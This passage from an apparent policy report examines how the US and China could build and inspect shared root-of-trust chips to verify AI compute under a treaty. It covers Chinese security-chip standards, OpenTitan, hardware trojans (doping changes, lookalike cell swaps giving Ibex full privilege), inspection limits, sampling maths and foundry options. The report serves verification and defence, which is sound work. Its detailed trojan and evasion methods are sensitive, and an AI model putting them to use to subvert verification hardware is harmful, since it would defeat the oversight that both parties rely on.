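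Cars and household devices account for many of the known shipments. Gasgoo's *Cercis Semiconductor Auto-Grade Chip Shipments Top 10 Million, RISC-V Clears Another Hurdle* (2026) reports on a chip company incubated by the carmaker Great Wall Motor. The company may therefore have had a ready customer. The Chongqing study credits Huawei with more than 50 million RISC-V chips for smart-home products in 2024, again without a source.

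Servers are at an earlier stage. More than ten companies in mainland China are developing RISC-V server chips, according to Huxiu, and one has delivered a 40-core processor. Software is a bottleneck. The Chongqing study found fewer than 3,000 RISC-V packages for openEuler, a Chinese operating system, compared with more than 30,000 for Intel-compatible and Arm processors. It also reports weak debugging tools and a shortage of processor designers. A verification chip runs only a few small programs, so the lack of packages would hardly affect it. The shortage of designers would matter more, since auditing a root of trust requires some of the same people.

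### The trusted cryptography module and the trusted platform control module

Many computers outside China contain a trusted platform module (TPM), a small security chip that follows a specification from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body with roots in IBM, Microsoft and Intel. As the computer starts, each program takes a digital fingerprint of the next one and sends it to the TPM. The TPM combines the fingerprint with the value already in one of its registers, so a later program cannot erase an earlier entry. When an outsider asks, the TPM signs the contents of the registers. The TPM records which programs ran but does not block any of them.

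China's trusted cryptography module (TCM) does the same job as the foreign Trusted Platform Module (TPM), but with Chinese cryptographic algorithms. The state regulator, the National Cryptography Administration, specified the TCM's interface in *Trusted computing* (2020), which replaced a 2012 version. China has not entirely excluded the TPM. Lenovo's *Enable TPM/TCM*, part of a server manual, states that customers in mainland China cannot use the server's integrated TPM but can install either a TCM or a TPM on an adapter card.

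The trusted platform control module (TPCM) has much more control over the computer. The national standard for it, *GB/T 40650-2021* (2021), requires "active measurement" and "active control" of the computer. According to openEuler's *Trusted Platform Control Module*, the module has its own processor, memory and firmware, and companies can make it as a card, a chip or a block inside a larger chip. It uses a TCM for cryptography.

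Huawei's *Trusted Computing 3.0* describes a version for the company's Arm-based Kunpeng servers. Huawei places the TPCM in the server's management controller, which switches on first and controls the power. Fixed code in the controller checks the firmware and the boot loader before the main processor may run anything. Once the server is running, a program in the operating system keeps sending reports to the module. If the module finds unauthorised software, it can stop the process, disable a processor core or restart the whole server. Huawei, which sells these servers, claims that nobody can bypass the first check.

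Chinese descriptions contrast this active control with the "passive" designs of the previous generation. The contrast is fair for the TPM but less so for OpenTitan, since Earl Grey's passthrough mode also lets it check another processor's firmware. For a treaty, it matters more who controls the module. In the system that openEuler describes, a central management platform from an outside vendor writes the protection policies and sends them to every server. This is convenient for an ordinary company, but a prover under a treaty would fear it, because whoever ran the platform could halt the other side's machines.

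The TPCM is also an entirely Chinese project. Huawei, the server maker Inspur and the processor company Phytium helped draft an industry specification for versions in management controllers, Zhang, Liu and colleagues' *基于BMC的TPCM技术规范*. In *Dual system trusted terminal computing architecture based on TPCM RoT*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that conventional computers lack an independent protective component, and propose building terminals around the module. These standards and papers specify what a TPCM must do but, like the RISC-V standard, they do not let a reader check the circuits of any particular chip.

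### Chinese security chips with RISC-V processors

Chinese companies have put RISC-V processors into security chips too, but in these products "open" seldom means that outsiders can read the design. In August 2024 Tongxin Microelectronics launched the E450R as the world's first security chip with an open architecture. Xu, reporting for the trade newspaper China Electronics News, explained what the company meant. The hardware uses an open instruction set that the company can trim and extend, and the software includes programming interfaces, an operating system kernel and tools for developers. Xu's report mentions no published design code. OpenTitan's coalition had already validated sample chips of Earl Grey, whose digital logic anyone can read, six months earlier. (English readers may know the E450R as a Unisoc product, because Tom's Hardware's *China's Unisoc launches 'world's first' open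 architecture RISC-V security chip* named the wrong company.)

Another example is Fangcun Microelectronics' T690, a security processor for cars. Design & Reuse's *方寸微电子基于芯来RISC-V内核的安全MPU成功回片* reports that the chip has a built-in module for keys and cryptography, and that it meets the second level of China's cryptographic requirements and Common Criteria level EAL5+. Its RISC-V cores come from Nuclei, so Fangcun would presumably need Nuclei's permission to publish the whole design.

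The clearest case of open Chinese security work on RISC-V is Penglai, a software trusted execution environment released by researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the company TrustKernel (2019). It isolates a sensitive program from the rest of the computer. The chip company StarFive later adopted it, according to Design & Reuse's *RISC-V TEE "Penglai Enclave" officially entered StarFive chip platform* (2022). In a verification chip, Penglai could keep the counting program apart from other code, but the chip would still need a root of trust to prove to the verifier that a genuine copy of Penglai had started.

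Su, He and colleagues, engineers at Inspur, the RISC-V processor company RiVAI and other firms, reviewed the field in *龙蜥社区 RISC-V 可信计算技术实践白皮书*, a white paper for the Chinese operating system community OpenAnolis. They found that separate TPM chips for RISC-V computers were still at an early stage and that developers mostly worked with emulators. Research groups had also built TPM functions into a RISC-V processor's own firmware, which avoids the extra chip but leaves the keys dependent on the main processor. In a test they report, a TPM 2.0 system on RISC-V passed 12 checks with Chinese algorithms, so one device can combine the international interface with Chinese cryptography, as a shared chip would probably have to.

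### Chinese involvement in OpenTitan and Caliptra

All About Circuits' *OpenTitan Partners Release First Open-Source Chip to Commercial Market* lists nine partners, none of them from mainland China. Two, Nuvoton and Winbond, are Taiwanese, which could be awkward for Beijing. Caliptra's best-known backers are American. OpenTitan has more than 300 contributors, some of whom may well work in China, but its website does not break down the total by country.

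Chinese engineers can learn about OpenTitan in their own language. *RISC V 开源芯片项目*, on the Chinese electronics site Elecfans, introduces its design and uses, with the Earl Grey datasheet attached. There is no public sign of a Chinese company contributing to either project or adapting its design. This is only weak evidence that none has done so, because OpenTitan's licence lets companies keep their changes private.

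A Chinese laboratory could begin auditing OpenTitan's public code without waiting for an agreement. The audit would show whether Chinese officials could ever accept the design, and it would cost far less than developing a joint chip.

### Would China share a root of trust or insist on its own?

Alibaba vice-president Qi Xiaoning told a conference in July 2026 that companies from the United States, China, India, Brazil and Europe were working on RISC-V "as one unified ecosystem" (Shen 2026, *World working together ‘as one ecosystem’ on RISC-V chip research*). Alibaba sells RISC-V cores and gains from a large international market, so he had a commercial interest in this view. But Chinese engineers do some of what he described. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' software institute describes its approach to development tools as "upstream first, long-term contribution" in its RuyiSDK (2026) slides,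 meaning that it sends improvements to the worldwide projects instead of keeping a separate Chinese version. Its tools also support boards with chips from the American company SiFive.

Su and colleagues come closest to the reasoning behind a shared root of trust. They write that RISC-V lets universities, companies and security researchers examine hardware, so that trust can rest on evidence rather than a supplier's word. They also claim that this transparency removes the possibility of hidden backdoors, which goes too far because the RISC-V standard leaves each designer free to add circuits. But their principle is sound for a published design such as OpenTitan, and it matters that engineers from major Chinese hardware companies endorsed it.

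There is at least as much evidence for the opposite reading. Huxiu's article argues that a country wants a processor architecture that is its own, under its control and rich in software. The older options meet only some of these conditions. Intel's architecture has the software but is under foreign control. Arm's is available under licence but never becomes truly Chinese. A private national architecture would be Chinese and controllable, but few programmers would write for it. According to the article, only RISC-V might meet all three conditions, and the industry already regards it as China's "home ground". Xinhua (2026) reported that a vice president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences spoke of a "Chinese solution" for the country's information technology industry at the launch of new XiangShan products in March 2026. Huanqiu's *我国芯片攻关再突破!有何技术优势,带来哪些重要成果?*, which covered the same launch,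 praised RISC-V because no single company could cut off the supply.

Official documents support both readings. The MIIT plan requires officials to combine self-reliance with opening up. It lists international cooperation as a goal for RISC-V and includes a RISC-V industry conference as a way to help companies expand abroad. It also requires officials to promote "domestic goods for domestic use" in electronics supply chains. The January 2026 call for standards covers both the international base instruction set and "China's independent extended instruction set standards" for high-performance computing and AI. Such extensions could split the software for large processors, but they would matter less for a root of trust, which can work without them.

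The argument from cooperation has a more serious weakness. Companies in rival countries can work together on RISC-V because they do not have to reveal their designs. CSIS's *What RISC-V Means for the Future of Chip Development* reassures American policymakers that firms agree on the standard but keep their sensitive technology in their own products. A shared root of trust, by contrast, would require both sides to open the complete design and perhaps the factory's files. Years of successful work on the standard, including Alibaba's seat on the board of RISC-V International, are therefore only modest evidence that China would accept a joint chip.

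The benefits of a common software ecosystem also give China little reason to use a shared root of trust. By Huxiu's reasoning, China has a strong motive to stay with the international standard for phones, laptops and servers, because these must run programs from all over the world. A root of trust runs only a handful of programs, which its maker can write, so China would lose little by making a purely domestic one. Its companies could start from the TCM and TPCM standards. A domestic root of trust is the more likely choice for Chinese government servers.

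Under a treaty, China would need a chip that the United States also trusts. It could not expect American data centres to install a TPCM while refusing American chips in Chinese ones. Experience with RISC-V would help China negotiate whether it preferred a shared design or its own. Its engineers could look for flaws in OpenTitan, replace parts they disliked and advise their government on whether the result was safe. They could also build a national alternative if the talks failed. Having that option might make Chinese officials more confident about joining, or more willing to hold out for a Chinese design.

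Beijing could keep TPCMs in ordinary servers and accept a shared chip only in the data centres that an agreement covered. Domestic modules could also protect the machines containing the shared chip, as long as they could not alter its records.

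## Checking that a finished chip matches the published design

OpenTitan's code is public, but several companies handle the design between that code and the finished chips in data centres. Someone at any of them could insert a hardware trojan, a hidden, deliberate change to a chip's design or manufacture. Engineers in both countries can check the design thoroughly while it is still a computer file. Checking the silicon is slower, and some changes may escape every available method.

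### From design code to package

Synthesis software first converts the design code into a netlist, which lists the chip's logic gates and the connections between them. A dishonest engineer or the software's supplier could add gates at this step. To catch this, engineers run a second program that tries to prove that the netlist and the code always give the same outputs for the same inputs. American and Chinese teams could each do this with their own tools, so a trojan would have to escape both checks. The teams would also have to account for legitimate differences, since engineers add test circuits and late corrections that the public code may lack.

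The published code helps greatly because it gives inspectors a trusted reference. Without one, they have to search the netlist for suspicious patterns, which works badly. In *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs*, Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2025) put trojan-like patterns into netlists as large as those of commercial chips, and leading machine-learning detectors failed to find them.

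Software then turns the netlist into a layout by assigning each gate a place on a grid and routing the wires through layers of metal above (Trippel, Shin and colleagues, 2019, *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries*). The gates are standard cells, small ready-made circuits from the foundry's library. An engineer or contractor working on the layout could add cells or reroute wires. A standard check extracts the circuit from the finished layout and compares it with the netlist. Inspectors would need the foundry's confidential description of each cell's contents to run this check independently.

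The design house sends the layout to the foundry, which makes masks, the plates it uses to print each layer of the chip. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who swaps a few cells in the layout, either by intercepting the file or by working inside the foundry. One employee with access to the file could do it, and the factory would then run as normal. The team recommends signed files, strict access controls and change logs as a baseline. These measures protect the handover, but they cannot show that the masks are faithful to the design. The masks never exactly match the file that the two governments approved, because the foundry adjusts the pattern to compensate for the way light distorts such small shapes.

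The foundry has the most power to alter the chips while it processes the wafer, the silicon disc that holds them. It could use a different mask or change the doping, the traces of other elements that control how each transistor conducts. The silicon is the only independent evidence of what the foundry did.

Packaging adds another risk, even if the foundry is honest. NLnet, a foundation that funds open technology, notes on its project page *Silicon verification* that wafers cross the globe several times for packaging, testing and assembly. Anyone along the way could substitute a different chip, and the label would not reveal it. In *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (2023), hardware engineer Andrew Huang recalls opening memory cards all labelled as the same Kingston product and finding many different chips inside. An ordinary X-ray would have shown each chip's size and connecting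 wires, but little of its circuit.

### What a trojan looks like to an inspector

Some trojans add logic, which an attacker can do by putting working gates where designers would fill gaps in the layout with dummy cells. An inspector with a microscope would see a gate where the layout shows a dummy cell. Electrical measurements can detect the power that extra gates draw, but they are less sensitive. According to *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015), they typically miss trojans more than three to four orders of magnitude smaller than the chip. On a chip with a million gates, a trojan of fewer than 100 gates would probably go undetected.

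Yang and colleagues showed in 2016 that an attacker needs to add very little to a chip to compromise it. Their A2 trojan, as Trippel and colleagues describe it, is an analogue circuit added to a processor's finished layout. It is too small to change the chip's power use noticeably, and ordinary tests are very unlikely to trigger it. But it takes up space and needs a wire to the circuit it attacks, so a microscope could in principle detect it.

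In 2013, Becker and colleagues described a trojan that a foundry can insert only by changing the doping of transistors already in the design, leaving every cell and wire where the layout puts it. Huang writes that most forms of inspection would miss such a change, including electron microscopes and the best X-ray methods. Dorschel and colleagues are slightly more hopeful, citing later work that makes doping visible in an electron microscope, but they expect uniformly good images of a whole chip to be costly and difficult to produce.

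Trippel and colleagues argue that doping trojans are simple and hard for the attacker to control, so tests after manufacture can catch them. This is plausible for ordinary logic, where a tester knows the correct output, but less reassuring for a random number generator, which has no correct output to compare against. OpenTitan's noise source is also one of its closed parts.

### The electron microscope experiment

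*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Kison and colleagues, 2023) describes the best public test of comparing chips with their designs. The test used four real chips from successive manufacturing generations, which the industry labels in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for newer generations with smaller transistors. For each chip, a "red team" added four cells and replaced six at random positions in the layout files. It changed the files because the chips had already been made, but the comparison works the same way whether the layout or the chip is altered. A "blue team" then had to find the differences without knowing where they were.

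The blue team ground and etched away the silicon from the back of the chip to expose its lowest layer. They took overlapping images of this layer with an electron microscope, then used software to join the images and align them with the layout. Where the layout showed filler, the software checked for vias, the small vertical metal connections that working cells have. Everywhere else, it compared each cell with another of the same type from the same chip.

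Dorschel and colleagues later reanalysed the same images using the exact positions of the vias. The table shows both sets of results. The false alarms it lists are from the search for replaced cells.

| Generation | Cells on chip | Added cells found (2023) | Replaced cells found (2023) | False alarms (2023) | Replaced cells found (2026) | False alarms (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
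| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | Over 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

The first analysis found 37 of the 40 changes, and the three it missed were all replaced cells on the 28 nm chip. In Innovations Report's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, Puschner called the results grounds for "cautious optimism". An analyst can check a few hundred false alarms by eye, and dust or debris caused many of them. The new method caught every change, but at 65 nm it misclassified bright spots in the images as vias. Dorschel and colleagues suggest using both methods, since they fail for different reasons.

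These samples are small for a treaty to rely on. Finding six out of six changes is statistically compatible with a true detection rate as low as about 61%, and finding three out of six is compatible with anything from about 12% to 88%. The red team also placed its changes at random, whereas a real attacker would choose the changes that are hardest to see.

The work is slow but feasible. Puschner and colleagues report 23 to 53 hours of imaging per chip, plus two to five hours of computing, for areas of about one to two square millimetres. At the rate for their 28 nm chip, imaging a chip 4 mm on a side would take about 25 days. Imaging time also depends heavily on the magnification and the number of pixels. For a 1.5 mm square chip, a table in the University of Florida's *Lecture 11 Trojan Scanner* (2021) gives times from a few minutes to almost 31 days, depending on these settings.

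The method compares cells on the chip with one another, so inspectors need to know which cell belongs where, but they don't need the foundry's confidential drawing of each cell. The layouts in the team's public dataset, *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs*, show only the outlines of the cells. This is useful for two governments that distrust each other, because a foundry might agree to release that much to both. However, the method would miss a change that the foundry made to every copy of a cell, because the copies would still match.

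### Cells that look alike

After the 2023 experiment, it was unclear why the 28 nm chip had been so difficult to check. Steffen Becker, one of the researchers, told the trade fair COMPAMED that image quality gets worse as transistors shrink and that a better microscope might help. Dorschel and colleagues, including Becker, have since found that the cells themselves are a large part of the problem.

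Researchers combined up to 50 images of each type of cell into a clean map of its vias, which largely removed dust and noise. They compared every pair of cells that had the same width but different functions, scoring each pair from 0 (no vias in common) to 1 (identical vias). The average score was between 0.35 and 0.37 for the three older generations and 0.5 for 28 nm. Five pairs at 28 nm had identical via maps, as did one pair at 90 nm and one at 40 nm. No pair at 65 nm was identical, but the closest scored 0.97.

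Most of the lookalikes are logical opposites, such as a cell that passes a signal on and one that inverts it. A sharper image from the back would not distinguish the identical pairs, because their vias are in the same places. The team says imaging the lowest metal layer from the front would do little to help tell the opposites apart.

The researchers prepared layouts of Ibex, the processor core in OpenTitan, and swapped a handful of cells for their lookalikes. The altered core gave every program the highest level of access. On a verification chip, this could let unapproved software read secrets that the hardware was supposed to protect. The researchers did not manufacture the altered chips. They also acknowledge that a direct test of the protection would catch this particular change, because it would become obvious as soon as a program tried something forbidden. A version that stayed hidden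 until someone activated it would need many more swaps, which would give inspectors more to find.

Designers can avoid this problem by telling the software, before it produces the netlist, not to use any cell that looks identical to another. For the 28 nm library, this meant excluding nine types of cell, which increased area by 0.013% and power by 0.022% and reduced speed by 0.047%. An attacker could still insert the excluded cells, but they would no longer resemble anything in the design, so inspectors could detect the swap. Engineers need to assess each library only once, and they can do it without photographing a chip if the foundry shares the positions of the vias.

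A joint project should adopt this rule from the start, because it is too late to do so once the foundry has the layout. The rule deals only with swaps between cells in the foundry's own library. Dorschel and colleagues consider no practical defence feasible against a foundry that can change anything.

### Infrared inspection and the Baochip-1x

Inspecting a chip with an electron microscope destroys it, so the inspected chip can't be used in a server. Some X-ray methods can image the transistors without damage, but they need a particle accelerator the size of a building. Huang notes that there are few such accelerators in the world, and that someone could tamper with the chip on its way back from one.

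Huang's alternative is to photograph the chip in infrared after it is attached to its circuit board. Silicon becomes transparent at wavelengths of about 1,000 to 1,100 nm, and ordinary camera sensors respond weakly to this light once the user removes a filter. Huang shines an infrared lamp at the back of the chip and photographs the reflections from the lowest layer of metal. In *IRIS*, a 2024 talk under his pen name, bunnie, he put the cost at under 300 euros for a manual setup and about 5,000 euros for an automatic one.

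The images are much coarser than those from an electron microscope. They resolve features of about one micron (a thousandth of a millimetre), while a logic gate on a 28 nm chip is about 0.8 microns tall. An inspector can count memory blocks and see where the logic is dense, but can't identify individual gates. Huang considers an added functional block easy to detect and 10 to 100 extra gates "probably detectable", since adding them would normally disturb the arrangement of surrounding cells. A change confined to the wiring in the middle layers would not show in the image.

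Infrared inspection also requires the back of the silicon to be bare, and it doesn't work on heavily doped wafers, which scatter too much light. Huang's slides list Intel and, with a question mark, China's SMIC as foundries that use such wafers. If he is right about SMIC, the choice of foundry could determine whether this method can be used.

Huang has since helped to design a chip for this kind of inspection. *Baochip-1x*, a post on his blog bunniestudios, describes a security chip with RISC-V processors, made by the Taiwanese foundry TSMC at 22 nm. All the parts that compute are open to inspection, while the internal bus, the USB circuits and the analogue parts are closed. Huang compares the closed parts to wires, because whatever data goes in should come out unchanged. Users can test this from outside the chip, though he admits they cannot rule out a back door.

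He could afford the chip because he added his processors to unused space on another company's design. The chip therefore also contains a proprietary Arm processor, which is switched off in the Baochip version. The US and Chinese governments would be unlikely to accept a disabled processor whose design neither could inspect, so they would have to pay for their own masks.

Huang's clearest result so far concerns hidden memory. A few kilobytes of secret memory could hold hostile code without changing the chip's size or noticeably affecting its power use, and could be hidden from software behind a secret sequence of commands. In bunniestudios' *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (2026), he reports that the number of memory blocks in infrared images of the Baochip-1x matches the source code. The images also show how many columns each block has. Individual rows are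 too small to see, and Huang calls it "a coin toss" whether infrared would reveal an extra row added by someone with access to the foundry's memory designs. He estimates that such an attacker could hide at most a few dozen bytes. That is still enough for a copy of a secret key, although the attacker would also have to hide the circuits that used it.

Self-tests could check some of the detail that infrared imaging misses. A trojan might fake the answers to such a test, but it would need extra gates. Huang argues that if the test mixes in enough data from the chip's normal operation, the faking circuit becomes large enough to see. He roughly estimates that a few bits would be enough at 28 nm, though the camera would detect the extra gates only if they sat close together.

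Huang designed the method for people who want to check their own devices, and his talk doesn't cover attackers who have physical possession of the chip, which the prover would have. A tamper-proof enclosure to keep the prover out would also block the camera. Inspectors from both sides could photograph every chip just before sealing the enclosure, but after that they would have to rely on the seal.

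### Older transistors and their cost

Larger transistors make inspection easier. The infrared images in bunniestudios' *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates* show individual gates as separate dots on a 130 nm chip, but not at 22 nm. Electron microscopes can resolve much smaller features, but all the misses in the 2023 experiment were at 28 nm, where the cells also resemble one another most. The trend has exceptions, since the 90 nm and 40 nm libraries each contain an identical pair of cells and the 65 nm library has none. The two governments would do better to test several libraries than to assume the oldest is the safest.

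An AI accelerator needs the newest transistors to be fast, but a root of trust does not. Dorschel and colleagues laid out the Ibex core at 65 nm to run at 50 MHz, half Earl Grey's speed, under worst-case temperature and voltage. Flash memory is another reason to use an older process. According to bunniestudios, manufacturers have not been able to shrink it below 40 nm, and 22 nm is relatively advanced for a security chip. The Baochip-1x could use 22 nm because it has a newer type of memory.

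The main drawback of older transistors is that they take up more space. Based on the cell counts and areas that Puschner and colleagues report, the same amount of logic takes up about five times as much silicon at 65 nm as at 28 nm, and about seven times as much at 90 nm. These ratios are approximate because the chips had different designs. A larger chip costs more, uses more power and gives inspectors more area to photograph. But a root of trust is small compared with the accelerator beside it, so these drawbacks would probably be acceptable in a treaty. Larger features may also make it easier for the prover to probe the chip for its keys, so the designers would need to work harder on tamper resistance.

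A faster processor for monitoring the accelerator's traffic would be harder to build this way. If it needed a newer manufacturing process, inspectors could rely less on images of the processor, even if an older, well-inspected chip checked its firmware.

### Making the layout harder to alter

Designers can also try to leave no room in the layout for an attacker to add circuits. Some defences fill the gaps with circuits whose removal would show up in a test, and others crowd the wiring around sensitive parts. Trippel and colleagues measured how well such defences work on more than 60 layouts of three designs. Some defences were ineffective, and others helped but still left tens to thousands of ways to insert a known trojan.

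Eslami, Perez and Pagliarini (2023) note in *SALSy* that most of these ideas had never been tested in silicon. They made a 65 nm chip using their own method and found that it scored much better on security, with a modest increase in power. Their work and that of Trippel and colleagues cover only trojans that add circuitry, not those that alter doping or swap cells.

Logic locking tries to keep the foundry from understanding the design. The designer adds gates that work correctly only with a secret key, and loads the key after manufacture. *ASSURE* (Pilato, Basak Chowdhury and colleagues, 2020) offers a mathematical guarantee that someone with only the locked design cannot tell which of the possible circuits is the right one. The guarantee assumes that this person does not already know what the circuit does, but an open root of trust's design is public. The paper also describes attacks that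 recover the key by comparing a locked design with a working chip, and for OpenTitan the public code could take the place of the working chip.

Locking would also create a new secret, the key, and the United States and China would have to agree on who held it. Locking might still protect a few values that differ from the public design, but it poorly suits a project meant to let both sides see everything. Huang adds that once an attacker knows the key, a few gates are enough to bypass simple locking. Split manufacturing divides the chip between foundries so that neither sees the whole design. It also relies on secrecy, so open code removes most of its benefit.

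### How many chips to inspect

Because electron microscopy destroys the chip, inspectors can examine only a sample. Suppose that a fraction f of the chips in a large batch is altered, and that an inspection notices an altered chip with probability d. A chip picked at random then exposes the problem with probability f × d. All n samples miss it with probability (1 − fd)<sup>n</sup>, so the chance of finding at least one altered chip is

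1 − (1 − fd)<sup>n</sup>.

If 5% of the chips are altered and inspection detects every altered chip in the sample, a sample of 59 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. If inspection detects only half of them, the sample must grow to 119. If each chip takes 36 hours to image, as the small 28 nm chip did, one microscope would need about three months for 59 chips and six months for 119. Using more microscopes or imaging only the most important circuits would shorten this.

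The number of chips inspectors must sample depends heavily on the fraction that were altered. Assuming inspection always detects an altered chip, a 95% chance of finding at least one requires sampling 299 chips if 1% are altered and 2,995 if 0.1% are. If an attacker altered only ten chips in a batch of 100,000, inspectors would have to destroy about 26,000 to have the same chance.

Sampling helps the verifier more than the prover. To hide a large training run, a cheating prover would need false records from many chips, perhaps a tenth of the total. Inspecting 29 chips would probably catch at least one of these, if the inspections never missed an altered chip. Sampling is less help to a prover who fears leaks, because one planted chip in the right server might be enough to leak secrets. Infrared imaging is more useful to this prover because it leaves chips intact, so inspectors can photograph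 all of them and look for any that differ from the others.

Inspectors must also pick the sample at random, after the chips arrive. If the foundry or the prover could predict which chips the inspectors would take, it could make sure those were clean. Each side could pick half of the sample from sealed boxes and watch the other side's half being tested.

The formula also assumes that each inspection's chance of detecting an alteration is independent of the others. This is reasonable when dust or a blurred image causes the misses, because the next chip will have dust in a different place. If the foundry has altered every chip (f = 1) and each inspection has a 50% chance of detecting it, inspecting five chips gives a 97% chance of detecting the alteration at least once.

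Sampling fails when every chip has the same alteration and the inspection method cannot detect it. A change to a mask can cause this, because a mask prints the same pattern on every chip. Then d is 0, and the formula gives 1 − 1<sup>n</sup>, which is 0 for any number of samples. Inspectors could photograph 10,000 chips with altered doping and find that they all matched the layout.

In practice, inspectors would not know whether the method could see the alteration. Suppose they think there is a 50% chance that it can, and that if it can, it never misses an altered chip. If they put d = 0.5 into the formula for a batch with 5% altered chips, 119 samples seem to give 95% confidence. The true figure is just under 50%, and testing more samples cannot raise it above 50%. To do better, they need a method that fails for different reasons, such as an electrical test or an image that shows doping.

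The two governments should therefore use different checks for different kinds of change. To find changes made to every chip, they could examine a handful in detail, using the electron microscope on all of the logic and dopant-sensitive imaging on the key storage and the noise source. To find substituted chips, they could photograph every chip in infrared and send any that look unusual to the laboratory, along with a random sample of the rest. If they still feared that the foundry could alter every chip in a way none of these methods would detect, they would need some control over who manufactured the chips.

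## Who makes the chips: one foundry, two foundries, or separate chips that check each other

The United States and China could control manufacturing in three ways. One foundry could make every chip while both governments watch. Each country could make its own chips from the same published design and let the other test samples. Or they could share no chip, and accept a record only when an American chip and a Chinese chip produce the same result.

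Harack and colleagues distinguish hardware that the parties can verify by inspecting the finished product from hardware they would have to make together because nobody could check it afterwards. They put leading AI chips in the second group. Such a chip has tens of billions of transistors, and no known method can image them all without destroying it. There is also no known way to prove that two of these chips are identical, so a few dozen clean samples do not guarantee that the next chip is clean. A root of trust made with older, larger transistors is much closer to the first group, although most imaging would still miss changes to its doping.

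### What the two countries can manufacture

China is short of capacity at the newest chip generations, but both countries have foundries for the older processes that suit a root of trust. In the United States, SkyWater in Minnesota makes chips at 90 and 130 nm, and GlobalFoundries in New York State makes them at 12 and 14 nm. In China, SMIC offers a range of processes at 28 nm and above and has made 7 nm chips for Huawei, while Hua Hong specialises in the built-in flash memory that security chips use.

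The order would also be small. Suppose a treaty needs 100,000 chips, each 4 mm by 4 mm, made at 28 nm. A 300 mm wafer holds about 4,250 of them, so a normal production lot of 25 wafers would be enough if nearly all the chips worked. At 65 nm, the same logic needs about five times the area, so the order would grow to about five lots. Large foundries process tens of thousands of wafers a month. Inspectors could realistically follow every wafer in an order this small, but the customer would have little commercial power to make a foundry open its files.

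The files for at least one old process are already open. In 2020 Google and SkyWater published a process design kit for SkyWater's 130 nm process, including drawings of its standard cells. Chinese inspectors could compare a chip with those drawings without asking the foundry for anything. The chip would be large and probably slower than today's Earl Grey, and an American foundry would still make it.

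### One foundry under joint observation

The two governments would first approve a single layout and record its digital fingerprint. Inspectors from both would watch the mask maker load the approved file. They would also seal the masks between production runs and accompany the wafers through the factory and the packaging plant. Each side would then take random samples of the chips for its own laboratory, and the rest would go to data centres in both countries.

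This arrangement leaves only one layout, one cell library and one noise source to audit, and anything either side learns applies to every chip. It also discourages crude sabotage, since an obvious weakness in every chip would expose the saboteur's own country too. A backdoor that requires a secret 128-bit number avoids this risk, because nobody without the number could use it.

The location is harder to settle. The US or Chinese government could pressure employees of a foundry in its own country. Most of the alternatives are in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, Singapore, Israel and Europe. Beijing would probably object to Taiwan and might regard most of the others as too close to Washington. Singapore may be the easiest to defend, but GlobalFoundries and Taiwanese companies own some of its foundries. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* suggests neutral verification authorities and ways to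 share factory data while protecting a company's secrets. This could make a foundry more willing to admit inspectors, but both governments would have to trust the authority's staff.

Observers could confirm that a wafer went into a machine and came out, but they would have to rely on the machine's display or on later tests to know how much dopant it had added. Both governments would therefore be trusting that neither the foundry's equipment nor the few people who program it had made a change that imaging would miss. A saboteur working for the verifier could use such a change to steal the prover's secrets, and one working for the prover could use it to falsify records.

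### Two foundries and an exchange of samples

In the second arrangement, an American foundry and a Chinese foundry each manufacture chips from the same design code, and each country sends the other randomly chosen chips to test. The chips would behave alike but have different layouts, because each foundry has its own cells, memory and analogue circuits. Each side would therefore have to audit two layouts and two noise sources.

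In return, each side would have a comparison chip it made itself. Engineers could feed millions of identical inputs to an American chip and a Chinese chip and investigate any difference in the digital outputs. This would catch manufacturing errors and carelessly designed trojans, but not a trojan that activates only on a secret trigger.

The governments would still have to decide whose chips go into whose data centres. Each country should install the chips it made and let the other test a sample of them, because sampling is better at catching widespread false records than at catching a single chip that leaks data. The drawback is that each country would make the chips that report on it.

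The danger for the verifier is that someone alters every chip in a way its laboratory cannot detect. With one jointly observed foundry, someone would have to make that change in front of inspectors from both countries. With two foundries, the prover's own engineers run the factory, and they have the most to gain from falsifying records. Admitting American observers to the Chinese plant and Chinese observers to the American one would reduce this risk but remove much of the convenience of manufacturing at home.

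### Two chips hash the same data

With separate chips that check each other, neither country has to trust the other's silicon. Petrie and Aarne list a version of this as one way to guard against backdoors. Processors from several manufacturers run the same instructions and compare their outputs. Harack and colleagues leave open the question of whether two untrusted, independently designed devices could produce matching fingerprints of a data centre's network traffic.

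*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* is a 2026 working draft by Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit in California. It describes in detail a system that relies on optical parts that both sides can inspect and on chips that check one another.

Suppose a Chinese data centre sends an AI model's answer to a customer over an optical fibre. The United States wants a fingerprint of the answer so that it can ask for a check later. China wants to be sure that the American chip sends home only the fingerprint.

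1. A splitter, which is a passive piece of glass, copies the light to an American chip and a Chinese chip.
2. Each chip computes a hash of the same bytes. If the bytes were the three letters "abc", every correct chip using the SHA-256 standard would produce the same 256-bit number, which begins ba7816bf when written in hexadecimal.
3. The American chip sends its hash out on a second fibre. Another splitter gives the Chinese chip a copy, which it compares with its own result.
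4. A Chinese relay turns the light into an electrical signal and back into light, then sends the hash on at a time that the American chip did not choose. This removes any message hidden in the timing or the colour of the light.
5. A third splitter shows the American chip what the relay sent, so the relay cannot change the hash unnoticed.

If the American chip replaces the hash with 256 bits of stolen data, the Chinese chip detects the difference at step 3, and the relay can hold back the message. If the relay alters a genuine hash, the American chip detects it at step 5. The United States would need to control the Chinese chip as well as its own to get stolen data past the check.

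The chip sends no timestamp, because the last digits of a precise time could carry hidden data that nobody could check. Instead, both governments record when the hash arrives.

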